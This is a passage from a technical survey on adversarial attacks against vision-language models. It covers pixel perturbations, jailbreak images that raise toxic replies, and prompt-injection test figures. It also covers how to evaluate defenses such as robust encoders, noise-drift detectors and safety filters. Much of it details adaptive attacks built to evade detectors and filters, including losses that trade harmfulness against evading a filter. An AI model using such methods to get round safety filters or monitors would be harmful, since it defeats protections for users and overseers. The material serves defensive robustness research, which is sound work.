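If GPT-5 scores 0.70 on clean images without PDA and 0.79 with it, the attack lowers its score by three points either way, so PDA gives no protection. If GPT-5 scores 0.90 both ways, the attack lowers its score by 23 points without PDA, and PDA restores nine of them. PDA raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on clean ImageNet-D images by 13 points, more than any gain in the table. The VQA-v2 results are more encouraging because PDA raised LLaVA's clean accuracy by only one point.

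Clean accuracy from another evaluation can't replace the missing figure. Nie and colleagues measured 69.6% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on clean VQA-v2 images, lower than the 81% Xu and colleagues report for GPT-5 under attack. The two groups must have used different questions or scoring rules.

The attack was also easy to resist. Even LLaVA kept far more accuracy under Xu and colleagues' PGD attack than under other groups' attacks, and they optimized the images on one model without including PDA in the optimization. The test shows that PDA improves answers on images prepared for a different model, but not whether it would help against an attacker who optimizes over several surrogates and many versions of the question.

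### Laboratories' own tests

Developers also test their own models, but a reassuring result may concern a different kind of attack. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes two tests from 2026, both of prompt injection, in which outside content carries instructions for the model. Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services, so the attacker could not adapt.

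Neither result measures how often attacks with optimized pixels succeed. A perturbation that makes a model identify a panda as a dog contains no instruction that a safeguard could detect.

### What hidden weights buy a defender

Keeping the weights private makes attacks less precise. In the linear soccer-ball example, a white-box attacker gained 10.6 logits at ε = 8/255. The attacker needed 4 to change the answer to "cube", or 7 with a defensive prompt in place.

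Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate model, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for 70% of the pixel values. If all weights are equally large, the other 30% cancel part of the gain, leaving 40% of it, or 4.2 logits. The attack then succeeds only without the prompt. A test with this attacker would make the prompt look like a complete defense, although a white-box attack would easily beat it.

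The attacker can improve the attack by adding surrogates, without learning anything new about the target. With three surrogates whose errors are independent, following the majority sign for each pixel value raises the agreement to 78% and the gain to 6.0 logits. With five, the figures are 84% and 7.2 logits, which is enough to defeat the prompt. Real surrogates share many errors, so the benefit of adding more shrinks sooner. Nie and colleagues' attack averaged 60% on six commercial models with one surrogate, 81.4% with three and 82.2% with four.

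Better methods can have the same effect as more surrogates. With the same three CLIP encoders and the same budget, an attack published in 2025 succeeded 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, and Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded 77.2%. A text-level defense that stopped the older attack might have succeeded mostly because that attack transferred poorly.

Hiding a model's weights makes it much harder to jailbreak the model or force an exact output, and attackers need larger perturbations or many queries. But this protection comes from secrecy, so a model with no defensive prompt has it too. To show that the prompt adds protection, a tester has to compare results with and without it under an attack that takes the prompt into account. The company that owns the model has the weights, so it can run this test with full gradients.

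## Robust image encoders and what text defenses add to them

Most of the defenses described so far don't change the image encoder's weights, so a small change in the pixels can still change the embeddings a great deal. Adversarial training does change those weights, and the only two papers whose reported robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce both relied on it. It also allows a fairer test of text defenses, because the model then applies the prompt or chain of reasoning to embeddings that still describe the picture.

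### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered every image:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

For the inner maximum, Mądry and colleagues attacked each training image x with correct answer y, using a few steps of PGD to look for a change δ that raised the loss. For the outer minimum, they adjusted the weights so that the classifier gave the correct answer to the altered image. They then attacked the next batch of images using the updated weights.

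Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Wang and colleagues, who built Delta2, estimate that the extra computation is five to ten times that of ordinary training. Zaremba and colleagues see a more fundamental problem, which is that the inner attack searches only the changes the developer has specified, and nobody can list in advance every change an attacker might make.

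### FARE and Delta2

FARE is the cheaper of the two approaches. Schlarmann and colleagues start with a finished CLIP encoder, g, and fine-tune a copy of it, g′, to minimize

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖g′(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

FARE trains a copy of CLIP's image encoder to match its output for an attacked image to the original encoder's output for the clean one, so the training needs no captions or labels. The copy's output on clean images also stays close to the original's, so it can replace CLIP in LLaVA without retraining the projector or language model. The fine-tuning took two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. In the gradient formula ∇L = Jᵀ · ∂L/∂H, FARE shrinks J, the effect of pixels on embeddings, which a defensive prompt cannot change.

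For Delta2, Wang and colleagues trained a new encoder from scratch, repeating CLIP's training on a web-scale collection of captioned images while using PGD to alter each image to make it match the wrong captions. To save computation, they began with small images and two PGD steps and finished with full-size images and four steps. They then instruction-tuned LLaVA, using PGD to alter the images to make the model's next token wrong. This second stage depended on the first, since trying it on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder produced a useless model.

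The table compares the models on clean images and under white-box attack at ε = 4/255. FARE was trained at ε = 2/255 and Delta2 at 8/255. The first two rows show accuracy in percent. The other two show CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people and can exceed 100. The figures for plain LLaVA-1.5 and FARE come from Schlarmann and colleagues, and those for Delta2 come from McDonald and colleagues.

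| Test | LLaVA-1.5, clean | LLaVA-1.5, attacked | FARE, clean | FARE, attacked | Delta2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 (questions) | 74.5 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 61.0 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 37.1 | 0.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 32.4 |
| COCO (captions) | 115.5 | 3.1 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 95.4 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 77.5 | 1.0 | 71.1 | 17.5 | 57.0 |

FARE still loses most of its accuracy when the attacker accepts any wrong answer, but it is far better at preventing a chosen output. Schlarmann and colleagues ran 10,000 attack steps to make LLaVA produce exact sentences at ε = 4/255. They succeeded in all 150 attempts on the plain model and in three on FARE. No attempt succeeded on a version of FARE trained at 4/255, but its clean accuracy was lower (68.3% on VQA-v2).

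The loss of accuracy on clean images varies greatly with the kind of image. When Schlarmann and colleagues used the encoders alone as classifiers, FARE averaged 67.0% across 13 datasets and CLIP 73.1%. On satellite photographs, FARE scored 25.4% and CLIP 62.6%. Wang and colleagues describe the loss from their own method as "little-to-no". That fits the ImageNet results, where Delta2's encoder classified 74.8% of clean images correctly and CLIP 76.6%. Delta2's encoder also did better than CLIP on sketches, but on a set of unusually difficult photographs it scored 46.1% and CLIP 77.5%. As a complete model, Delta2 was also less accurate than plain LLaVA-1.5 on the clean Attack-Bard photographs.

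### The inference-compute hypothesis

McDonald and colleagues propose that differences like these determine whether text defenses work. They hypothesize that extra computation at answer time adds more robustness when the components of an attacked input are closer to the model's training data, and call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH).

A security specification that tells the model to resist the attacker is useful only if the model can still follow instructions when it receives an attacked image, and an ordinary model often can't. A model trained on attacked images has also learned to follow instructions, so it may be able to follow them when an image is attacked, even if no training example combined the two. More reasoning or a more emphatic instruction could then help.

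The hypothesis leads to two testable predictions. First, extra computation should help robust models more than less robust ones, widening the gap between them. Second, less robust models should also benefit when the perturbation budget is smaller, because attacked images then stay closer to ordinary ones.

### Repeating the instruction

LLaVA-1.5 does not reason at length, so McDonald and colleagues gave it more text to read. They asked it for the shape, color or texture of the object in each of four pictures (the soccer ball, a speed limit sign, an iPod and a sea urchin), for 12 settings in total. The undefended prompt contained only the question. The defended prompts added an instruction to defer to a written description if the image conflicted with it, and included that description one to five times. The attacker ran white-box PGD for up to 100 steps with this text in the prompt.

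The table shows the mean number of steps before the model gave the attacker's answer. The ratio is the mean with five copies of the defense text divided by the mean with none.

| Model | ε | No defense text | One copy | Five copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 | 2.5 |
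| LLaVA-1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 | 1.4 |
| Delta2 | 16/255 | Attack failed | Attack failed | Attack failed | – |

Both predictions hold when the results are counted in steps. At 64/255, the text added about one step on plain LLaVA, 2.5 on FARE and 38 on Delta2. At 16/255, it added 8.4 steps on FARE. In a second version of the experiment, the question used the word "object" instead of naming the thing in the picture, and the budgets went down to 8/255. In that version, the text raised FARE's figure from 63.0 steps to 86.3 and plain LLaVA's from 6.0 to 10.0. In the single-instruction test on the baseball photograph and the InternVL results on Attack-Bard, text or reasoning also helped mainly after the encoder had become robust.

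The ratios support the hypothesis less. FARE's ratio is 1.4 at both budgets, so its larger gain at 16/255 may only mean that everything takes longer when the attack is harder. In the second version, at 64/255, FARE's ratio was 1.1, lower than plain LLaVA's 1.6. Only Delta2 stands out by either measure, and its ratio in the second version was even higher, at 4.4.

The linear soccer-ball example shows how the number of PGD steps could rise even if the model gets no better at following instructions. Overcoming the plain model's 4-logit lead for "round" took a budget of 3/255, and a prompt worth 3 logits raised that to 5.3/255. If adversarial training cut every weight to a quarter, overcoming the same leads would take 12/255 and 21/255. The prompt would still be worth 3 logits, but it would raise the required budget by nine brightness levels instead of about two. In both cases, the prompt multiplies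 the budget by 1.75. The comparison is loose because PGD steps are not the same thing as budget, but it suggests that FARE's results need no special explanation and that Delta2's might.

Repeating the text also mattered less than including it at all. On Delta2, the first copy accounted for two thirds of the added steps. The rise from 50.8 steps with one copy to 63.2 with five is uncertain, because the standard errors were 8 to 10 steps.

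The content of the text seems to matter. In one of the 12 settings, McDonald and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random tokens, and Delta2 went from 15.5 steps to between 18 and 37.5, with no steady rise as they added more tokens. This gain was smaller than the average gain from real descriptions, but it comes from two runs on one picture.

### What a higher step count means

At 64/255, the attack on Delta2 still succeeded with the defense text, but it needed 38 more PGD steps, which take very little compute.

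The 100-step limit could understate or overstate how hard these models are to attack. In the second version, Delta2's mean without defense text at 16/255 was 98.6 steps, which is what a single success would produce if McDonald and colleagues counted each failure as 100. Means close to 100 would then understate the difficulty, and some of FARE's runs at 8/255 probably failed. But 100 steps is a short attack compared with the 10,000 that Schlarmann and colleagues ran, and a longer attack might have succeeded more often.

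The attack may also have been poorly tuned for small budgets. McDonald and colleagues used a step size of 0.1. If that is on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, one step exceeds the budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), and PGD could do little more than flip pixel values between the two ends of their allowed range. An attack with smaller steps might succeed.

At 64/255, some of the successful attacks may not have been mistakes by the model. On plain LLaVA, the successful images looked like a ball covered in noise. On Delta2, the attack reshaped the ball into something like a cube, and adding more defense text forced the attacker to make the cube more convincing. A person might also call the final object a cube. This still helps the defender, because such a change is easy to notice.

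The defense text would be hard to use in practice because it contains the right answer. Someone who already has a reliable description of the ball doesn't need to ask about its shape. The experiment is useful for measuring how much a model relies on text over a corrupted image, but someone writing a real prompt could only warn the model that the image might be corrupted.

Finally, Delta2 differs from the other two models in more than its robustness. Its encoder is larger and was trained on different images and captions. Its language model was also trained on attacked images, whereas FARE changed only the encoder. Any of these differences could affect how well a model uses a written description. McDonald and colleagues did not test a model with Delta2's size and data but ordinary training. The three LLaVA models are also all small by current standards.

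### Swapping the encoder and keeping the language model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built versions of LLaVA-1.5 around eight image encoders, with the same language model and the usual two stages of training. Because they retrained the projector and language model, a robust encoder no longer had to imitate CLIP's output the way FARE's does. They also retrained FARE at ε = 4/255 and a higher image resolution.

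The table gives average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The attack had a budget of 8/255. It targeted, one at a time, several correct answers for each image and concentrated on the images where earlier attempts had failed.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0.0% |
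| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (attacked ImageNet photographs only) | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L (attacked images with captions) | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder it replaces, so its advantage does not come from a bigger network. Much like Delta2's encoder, it was trained on a web-scale set of attacked images with captions. ViT-B/16 was trained only on labeled photographs and did worse than FARE, though it is also a smaller network.

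A weaker attack would have hidden much of the difference. When Malik and colleagues attacked only one correct answer per question, plain LLaVA scored 26% on VQA-v2 at 8/255. Attacking several answers reduced its score to zero. This supports the suspicion that Xu and colleagues measured 39% for the same undefended model because their attack was weak.

Three further results trace the weakness mainly to the encoder:

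- Images optimized on plain LLaVA at 8/255 cut its COCO caption score from 126 to 2. On a version with the FARE encoder and the same kind of language model, the same images left the score at 114, close to its clean level of about 118.
- Combining a robust encoder with CLIP in one model removed most of the protection. Under the one-answer attack, accuracy on three of the question sets averaged 32% with the robust encoder alone, 17% with CLIP alone and 16% with both.
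- After an attack on the CLIP version, the image embeddings had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 with those of the clean image. In the most robust version, it was about 0.95.

The language model also contributes to failures under attack. For the model in the last row of the encoder table, adversarial instruction tuning kept the encoder fixed and trained the projector and language model on attacked images, which raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. The same tuning on a model with plain CLIP lowered its clean caption score from 100 to 55 and left its score under attack at zero, which matches what Wang and colleagues saw.

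Malik and colleagues also tested prompts on these models. In two, they told the model that the image might be, or definitely was, adversarially perturbed. In two others, they put a random string or an unrelated sentence before the question. Under the stronger attack at 8/255, these changes barely helped plain LLaVA but gave the robust versions some extra protection. The attacker had not prepared for the new prompts, which should have made the attack easier to resist, so the weak result for plain LLaVA counts against them as a defense. The gain for the robust versions is less certain, because an attacker who included the prompt when optimizing the attack might remove it.

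This agrees with McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis, using different models and holding encoder size constant. It is less clear whether the gain comes from following instructions. A random string contains no instruction, so any benefit from it would have to come from disrupting an attack optimized for the original prompt.

### Toxic replies without jailbreak training

The robust encoders learned to match captions or preserve embeddings, and their training didn't involve jailbreaks. Malik and colleagues tested whether the encoders' protection extends to jailbreaks. They optimized images to make each model produce toxic text, paired the images with about 1,200 toxic prompts and counted the replies that an automatic classifier rated as toxic.

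| ε | CLIP | FARE | AdvXLCLIP-L | AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 573 | 274 | 217 | 196 |
| 64/255 | 503 | 299 | 272 | 252 |
| 128/255 | 541 | 626 | 271 | 261 |

At 16/255, every robust encoder cut the number of toxic replies by more than half. At 128/255, FARE did worse than plain CLIP, while AdvXLCLIP-L still protected the model. The attack was probably not at full strength, because it produced fewer toxic replies with CLIP at 64/255 than at 16/255, even though the larger budget includes every image the smaller one allows.

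An earlier, smaller test shows how much of the remaining toxicity the image causes. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests. With a clean image, it complied with 12 using the CLIP encoder and 13 using FARE. An image attacked at 16/255 raised these counts to 24 and 15. FARE prevented most of the increase caused by the perturbation but did not reduce compliance with clean images. Safety training or a defensive prompt would have to address that baseline compliance.

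### Larger budgets, fog and printed words

Robust encoders slow the decline in accuracy as the perturbation budget grows, but they don't stop it. At 8/255, twice the budget used in its training, AdvXLCLIP-L lost half of its question-answering accuracy. FARE almost always resisted attacks that force a chosen caption when the budget was 4/255, but most of these attacks succeeded at 8/255.

Robust encoders can be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to other kinds of image change. Malik and colleagues applied common distortions at five levels of severity and measured the drop in COCO caption score from the mildest level to the most severe. With fog, the score fell by 14% for CLIP, 84% for FARE and 61% for AdvXLCLIP-L. With reduced contrast, it fell by 31%, 94% and 95%, respectively. The robust encoders performed better than CLIP under JPEG compression. Fog and low contrast change many pixels by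 far more than 4/255, so the training never covered them, and an attacker can produce both without computing a gradient. Training against small changes to every pixel also doesn't ensure protection against an attacker who completely repaints one small square, as Bailey and colleagues did.

Printed instructions are a separate problem, because a robust encoder is supposed to preserve what a picture shows, including its words. AdvXLCLIP-H, one of the robust encoders in Malik and colleagues' study, answered 42.3% of questions about text in clean images correctly, compared with 42.9% for CLIP. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary PGD attacks on Delta2 produced readable words in the image, although the attacks were not optimized to do so. When noise-like changes no longer work, adding words to the image is one of the remaining ways to attack the model. A prompt that tells the model to ignore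 commands in pictures then applies, because the command is visible.

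## How to test a multimodal defense against an informed attacker

A defense can withstand any number of attacks and still fail against the next one. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore advise anyone who has built a defense to try as hard as possible to break it. They wrote for people who defend image classifiers, but most of their advice also applies to vision-language models.

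Suppose a company protects its model by adding a defensive prompt, rephrasing each question in five ways and taking a vote over the answers. To measure how much protection this gives, a tester has to take several steps in order.

### Say what the defense should withstand

The tester starts by writing down the attacker's goal, access and budget. For example, the company might claim that an attacker who has the weights and can change every color value by up to 8/255 will get the answer "Cube" for at most 5% of ball photographs. Carlini and colleagues point out that without such details, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to disprove or trivially false. An image that works at 16/255 is worth reporting, but it does not refute a claim about 8/255.

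The attacker in the test has to know how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even if its whole design is public, except for a small secret such as an encryption key. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and the attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random choices made separately for each image qualify, as long as the attacker knows how the system makes them. The company can therefore keep the five paraphrases of a particular question secret, but not its method of paraphrasing.

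A hidden defensive prompt is less reliable as a secret. The company can replace it in a minute, but a user may get the model to repeat it, and an image optimized against several guesses at the prompt may also work against the replacement.

### Break the undefended model first

Next, the tester removes the prompt, the paraphrases and the vote, and attacks the bare model. If that model is plain LLaVA-1.5, PGD at 8/255 should cut its accuracy to almost zero. If accuracy stays well above that, as it did in the evaluation of PDA, the tester has to fix the attack before using it to judge the defense.

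Once the attack works, the tester puts the parts back one at a time to see which ones weaken it. These might include parts that nobody added for security, such as software that compresses every uploaded picture to save space. Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking a version that keeps such parts but has no defenses. If this version still looks robust, the attack is probably failing for a reason unrelated to the defense.

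Testing a defense with random parts requires an intermediate stage. The tester first removes the randomness by using the same five paraphrases every time, and checks that the attack succeeds. The tester then brings the randomness back gradually and averages the gradient over many random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT).

The vote has no useful gradient, so the tester needs a smooth substitute, such as the model's total loss over all the answers. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking such a substitute on a model whose only defense is the step the substitute replaces. If the attack fails even on that model, the substitute is poor.

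### Attack the whole system and each part that reads the image

The attack's loss should cover everything that stands between the pixels and the final answer. If the company also adds a detector D that blocks any image scoring above a threshold τ, the attacker's problem becomes:

maximize over δ: E[ L(f(x + δ), y) − β · max(0, D(x + δ) − τ) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the rest of the system, y is the correct answer, and E averages over the system's random choices. The second term penalizes the attacker only when the detector would raise an alarm. The tester has to try several values of β. If β is too small, the detector catches the image. If it is too large, the attack uses up its budget evading the detector, and the model still answers correctly.

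A combined loss like this can be hard to optimize, so the tester should also attack the parts separately. An image that moves the encoder's output toward its output for a cube may mislead the model no matter how the prompt is paraphrased. In an agent, the tester should attack both the scorer and the captioner that feeds it, each with its own attack, because a misled scorer can leave the agent worse off than it would be without one.

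Evaluators should then combine the results of all these attacks image by image. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another succeeds on images 31 to 80, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80%.

### Add other attacks and raise the limits

Gradient attacks can fail for reasons that don't affect other methods, so Carlini and colleagues recommend adding at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one that uses only the model's final answer. These attacks are slow, and some need more than 100,000 queries. They also worked badly on randomized models when Carlini and colleagues made the recommendation, so their failure against the company's random paraphrases would be weak evidence that the defense works.

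The best surrogate for a transfer attack is usually a model similar to the target, such as the same model without the defense, which the tester already has. An adversarially trained model can also be a good surrogate.

The tester then keeps doubling the number of PGD steps until the success rate stops rising. Carlini and colleagues remark that few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. White-box attacks on ordinary image classifiers at 8/255 generally level off between 100 and 1,000 steps, though some defenses have required a million. The step size and starting point also matter. About ten random starts per image are usually enough to show whether the result depends on where the attack begins.

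Finally, the tester raises ε until the attack succeeds every time. The resulting curve of success rate against ε is more useful than a single number because it shows how much, if at all, the defense increases the perturbation the attacker needs. The tester should report this curve alongside accuracy on clean images and, if the defense can refuse to answer, how often it refuses harmless requests at different settings.

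### Signs of a masked gradient

Several results can't occur if the attack is close to the best possible, so each of them suggests that the gradient is misleading the attacker:

- Accuracy stays high at enormous budgets. At about 128/255, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform gray, so accuracy should fall at least to the level of guessing. For a vision-language model this level can be well above zero, because the model may say that a ball is round without seeing it. The tester can measure it by asking the same questions about a gray picture.
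- A transfer attack or a gradient-free attack beats the white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have used either of those methods, so this shouldn't happen on average, and it should be rare for individual images.
- One large step does better than many small ones, or random noise finds adversarial images that PGD missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random samples on each of about a hundred images.
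- Averaging over more random draws keeps making the attack stronger. The reported accuracy then depends on where the tester stopped.
- The success rate falls as the budget grows. Every image allowed at 16/255 is also allowed at 64/255, so the larger budget can't really be worse for the attacker.

A test that shows none of these signs may still be too weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could pass every item on their checklist. They also say that some of the strongest defenses, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, don't meet every item.

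### Planting an adversarial image

The signs above are indirect because the tester doesn't know which adversarial images exist. A unit test removes this uncertainty by changing the model so that an adversarial image always exists. Zhang and colleagues applied a unit test designed by other researchers to the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

The tester keeps the defended classifier but replaces its last layer with a new one that has two arbitrary classes. The tester trains this layer so that each test image x belongs to one class and some image x′ within the perturbation budget belongs to the other. The tester must also adjust the layer so that random guessing doesn't easily find x′. Then the tester runs the attack from the original evaluation. Each x now has an adversarial image by construction, so if the attack finds none, the failure comes from the attack.

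The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" passed this test only 60% of the time, which was enough to show that the published robustness was unreliable without inventing a better attack.

The pass rate is a warning, but it can't be used to correct the original result. AutoAttack produced a 38% error rate against the defense on CIFAR-10. Dividing that by the pass rate of 0.6 would suggest a true error rate of about 64%, but the later attack reached 89%, perhaps because planted images are easier to find than the ones that fool the real classifier.

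A vision-language model has no small set of classes to replace, so a tester could attach a two-class layer to the output of its image encoder and leave any random noise or image cleaning in place. This would check whether the attack can get through the defenses that act on pixels, but not whether it can control what the language model writes.

### Scoring saved images with separate code

An attack can also look stronger than it is. The first published break of "Ensemble everything everywhere" ran several attack stages, each starting from the previous stage's output. Each stage was supposed to keep the image within 8/255 of the original, but the code measured the distance from that stage's starting image instead. After k stages, a color value could have moved by up to k × 8/255. With ten stages, a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 40 to 200, although the permitted range was 112 to 128.

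Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's two inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the report, and the defense still lost most of its robustness.

The current recommendation is to split the work between two programs. The first runs the attack and saves the finished images to disk. The second, which contains no information about the attack, loads the saved images and the originals, checks the size of every perturbation, runs the defense as published and computes the score. Saving the images in an ordinary 8-bit format also exposes attacks that work only with unrounded pixel values, because they fail once the files are reloaded.

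Like published code, saved images also let other people check the result. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating their security.

A scoring program can easily check whether an attack made the model say "cube", but judging whether a sentence or paragraph is harmful usually takes another language model, which can make mistakes or be fooled by the same attack. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

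### What a low success rate can hide

Suppose the attack fails on all 100 test photographs. Its true success rate p could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no success in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 3%. The test therefore rules out only success rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence.

For other sample sizes, when every trial fails, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. After 40 failures in a row, it is about 7%. Showing that an attack succeeds less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 trials with no successes.

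A low rate per attempt can also add up. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attacker makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the highest rate consistent with the 100 failures, a persistent attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A defense could therefore stop the attack on all 100 photographs and still usually fail against a persistent attacker.

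An attacker's chance of succeeding over repeated attempts depends on what varies between them. If the system is deterministic and the attack works on 2% of photographs, sending the same file 50 times is no better than sending it once, but an attacker who can choose among 50 photographs probably has one that works. In a randomized system, each upload of the same file is a new attempt, so an image that works on 20% of random draws has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten uploads. Whether one success is enough depends on the attacker's goal. A jailbreak needs to work only once, but a seller who wants shoppers' assistants to misread a price needs the attack to work on most of them.

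Small samples also make comparisons uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' final attack left the defense with 11.3% accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs. That spread reflects the defense's randomness on those images. The choice of images adds a standard error of about three points. Neither source of error matters much for a fall from 62% to 11%, but a gain of four points on 100 images would be weak evidence.

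All these limits apply only to the attack the tester ran. An attacker with a better method would face a different p, and testing more photographs can't rule that out.

### Attackers who don't know about the defense

Many recent defenses have never faced an informed attacker. *Beyond False Stability* (June 2026) is a clear example. It builds on the finding that attacked images are fragile under strong noise. The defense adds noise of up to 24/255 to the image and measures how far CLIP's output moves:

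drift(x) = ‖g(x) − g(x + noise)‖

If the drift exceeds 0.85, the system treats the image as attacked and applies a defense. Otherwise, it uses CLIP as usual.

The attacked images, made with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4/255 against plain CLIP, cut its average accuracy on eight sets of photographs from 76.1% to 0.01%. One version of the defense, which pushes a suspicious image away from its current position in CLIP's output, brought accuracy on these images back to 69.6%. Its accuracy on clean images was 73.2%.

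The paper argues that assuming an unaware attacker is appropriate because the drift measurement only detects attacks, while the underlying defenses work on the original image. But an informed attacker would target detection first. An image that keeps its drift below 0.85 never triggers the defense, so it goes to plain CLIP, which got almost none of the attacked images right. The drift has a gradient, so the attacker can add it to the loss and average over the noise. Nobody has reported whether an image can both stay below the threshold and fool CLIP with a perturbation within 4/255.

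The evaluation also includes three other kinds of attack, which lowered the average of clean and attacked accuracy by less than three points. One was a version of PGD with EoT. If it was also run on plain CLIP, as the general setup describes, EoT had no randomness to average over. More attacks add little to an evaluation when none of them takes the defense into account.

*FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption. Its attacker has CLIP's weights and gradients but knows nothing about what the operator does when an image arrives. The defense compares how far CLIP's output moves under weak and strong noise, then adds a counter-perturbation whose strength depends on the image. The table shows average accuracy on 16 sets of attacked images at ε = 1/255. It also includes TTC, an older defense that looks for images unusually stable under weak noise.

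| Defense | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| TTC | 39.2% | 6.9% |
| FPT-Noise | 55.1% | 56.9% |

AutoAttack is the stronger attack on plain CLIP, but FPT-Noise did slightly better against it than against PGD. Both attacks optimized their images against the undefended model, so an attack's strength on that model doesn't predict how well it works on the defended one. TTC lost 32 points when the attack changed, even though neither attack targeted it. A good result against one uninformed attacker therefore may not hold even against another.

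Carlini and colleagues reject tests that use only an attacker who doesn't know the defense. They call resistance to such an attacker a bare minimum that "in no way suggests" the defense will withstand further attacks. That is a little harsh for an operator who mainly wants to stop people from reusing old attack images. But publishing a defense reveals its design, and adaptive attacks have already defeated similar defenses for ordinary image classifiers.

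### Two tests with an informed attacker

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its defense both ways. The defense edits one layer of CLIP so that the changes typical of attacked images produce a strong signal in a direction the defender has chosen. If the signal exceeds a threshold, the system adjusts the image in three small steps, first moving its CLIP embedding away from its current position and then toward the region typical of clean images.

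Their informed attacker maximized the combined loss described above, which is the edited model's error minus β times the amount by which the signal exceeded the threshold. The attack ran for 10 steps at ε = 1/255 on ImageNet.

| β | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 (detector ignored) | 39.6% |
| 0.01 | 34.0% |
| 0.1 | 27.2% |
| 1 | 34.7% |

Accounting for the detector removed almost a third of the remaining accuracy. The attack got weaker again at β = 1, so a tester has to try several values of β. Choosing the best β for each image could only lower the 27.2%, perhaps by a fair amount.

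The loss also leaves out the repair step. At β = 0.1, CLIP without the defense classified only 0.3% of the attacked images correctly, so nearly all of the 27.2% classified correctly with the defense must be images that the system flagged and repaired. A full test would run the repair during the attack and approximate its gradient simply, for instance by treating the repaired image as equal to the original. It would also use far more than 10 steps. Wang and colleagues have shown that their defense still helps against an attacker who tries to avoid detection, but not how much it would help against one who also prepares for the repair.

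*VLMShield* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defense. VLMShield is a filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach the vision-language model. CLIP converts the request's text and image into 768 numbers each, and a small three-layer network uses all 1,536 to decide whether the request is malicious. At most 2.13% of existing attacks got through, even for kinds the network had not seen in training. The filter accepted 96.3% to 100% of harmless requests, depending on the test.

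Their informed attacker minimizes

(1 − λ) · L_adv + λ · L_evade

where L_adv is low when the model gives a harmful reply and L_evade is low when the filter considers the request harmless. At λ = 1, the attacker cares only about the filter. The table shows three results for the attack that changes both text and image. The last column is the product of the other two.

| λ | Requests that passed the filter | Harmful replies among those | Overall success |
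|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63% | 100% | 1.63% |
| 0.5 | 4.83% | 42.74% | 2.06% |
| 1 | 6.02% | 12.37% | 0.74% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that evading the filter necessarily makes a request less harmful. Their results show a trade-off for the attacks they tried, but the success rate at λ = 1 is suspiciously low. The attacker has the weights of an ordinary CLIP encoder and a small network, tries only to change the filter's verdict, and still fails 94% of the time. In other tests, PGD changed CLIP's answer on nearly every photograph. The attack isn't necessarily faulty, because text is harder to optimize and the words alone may trigger the filter. To find out, a tester could raise the steps and the budget at λ = 1 until almost everything passes the filter, and only then measure how many replies are still harmful.

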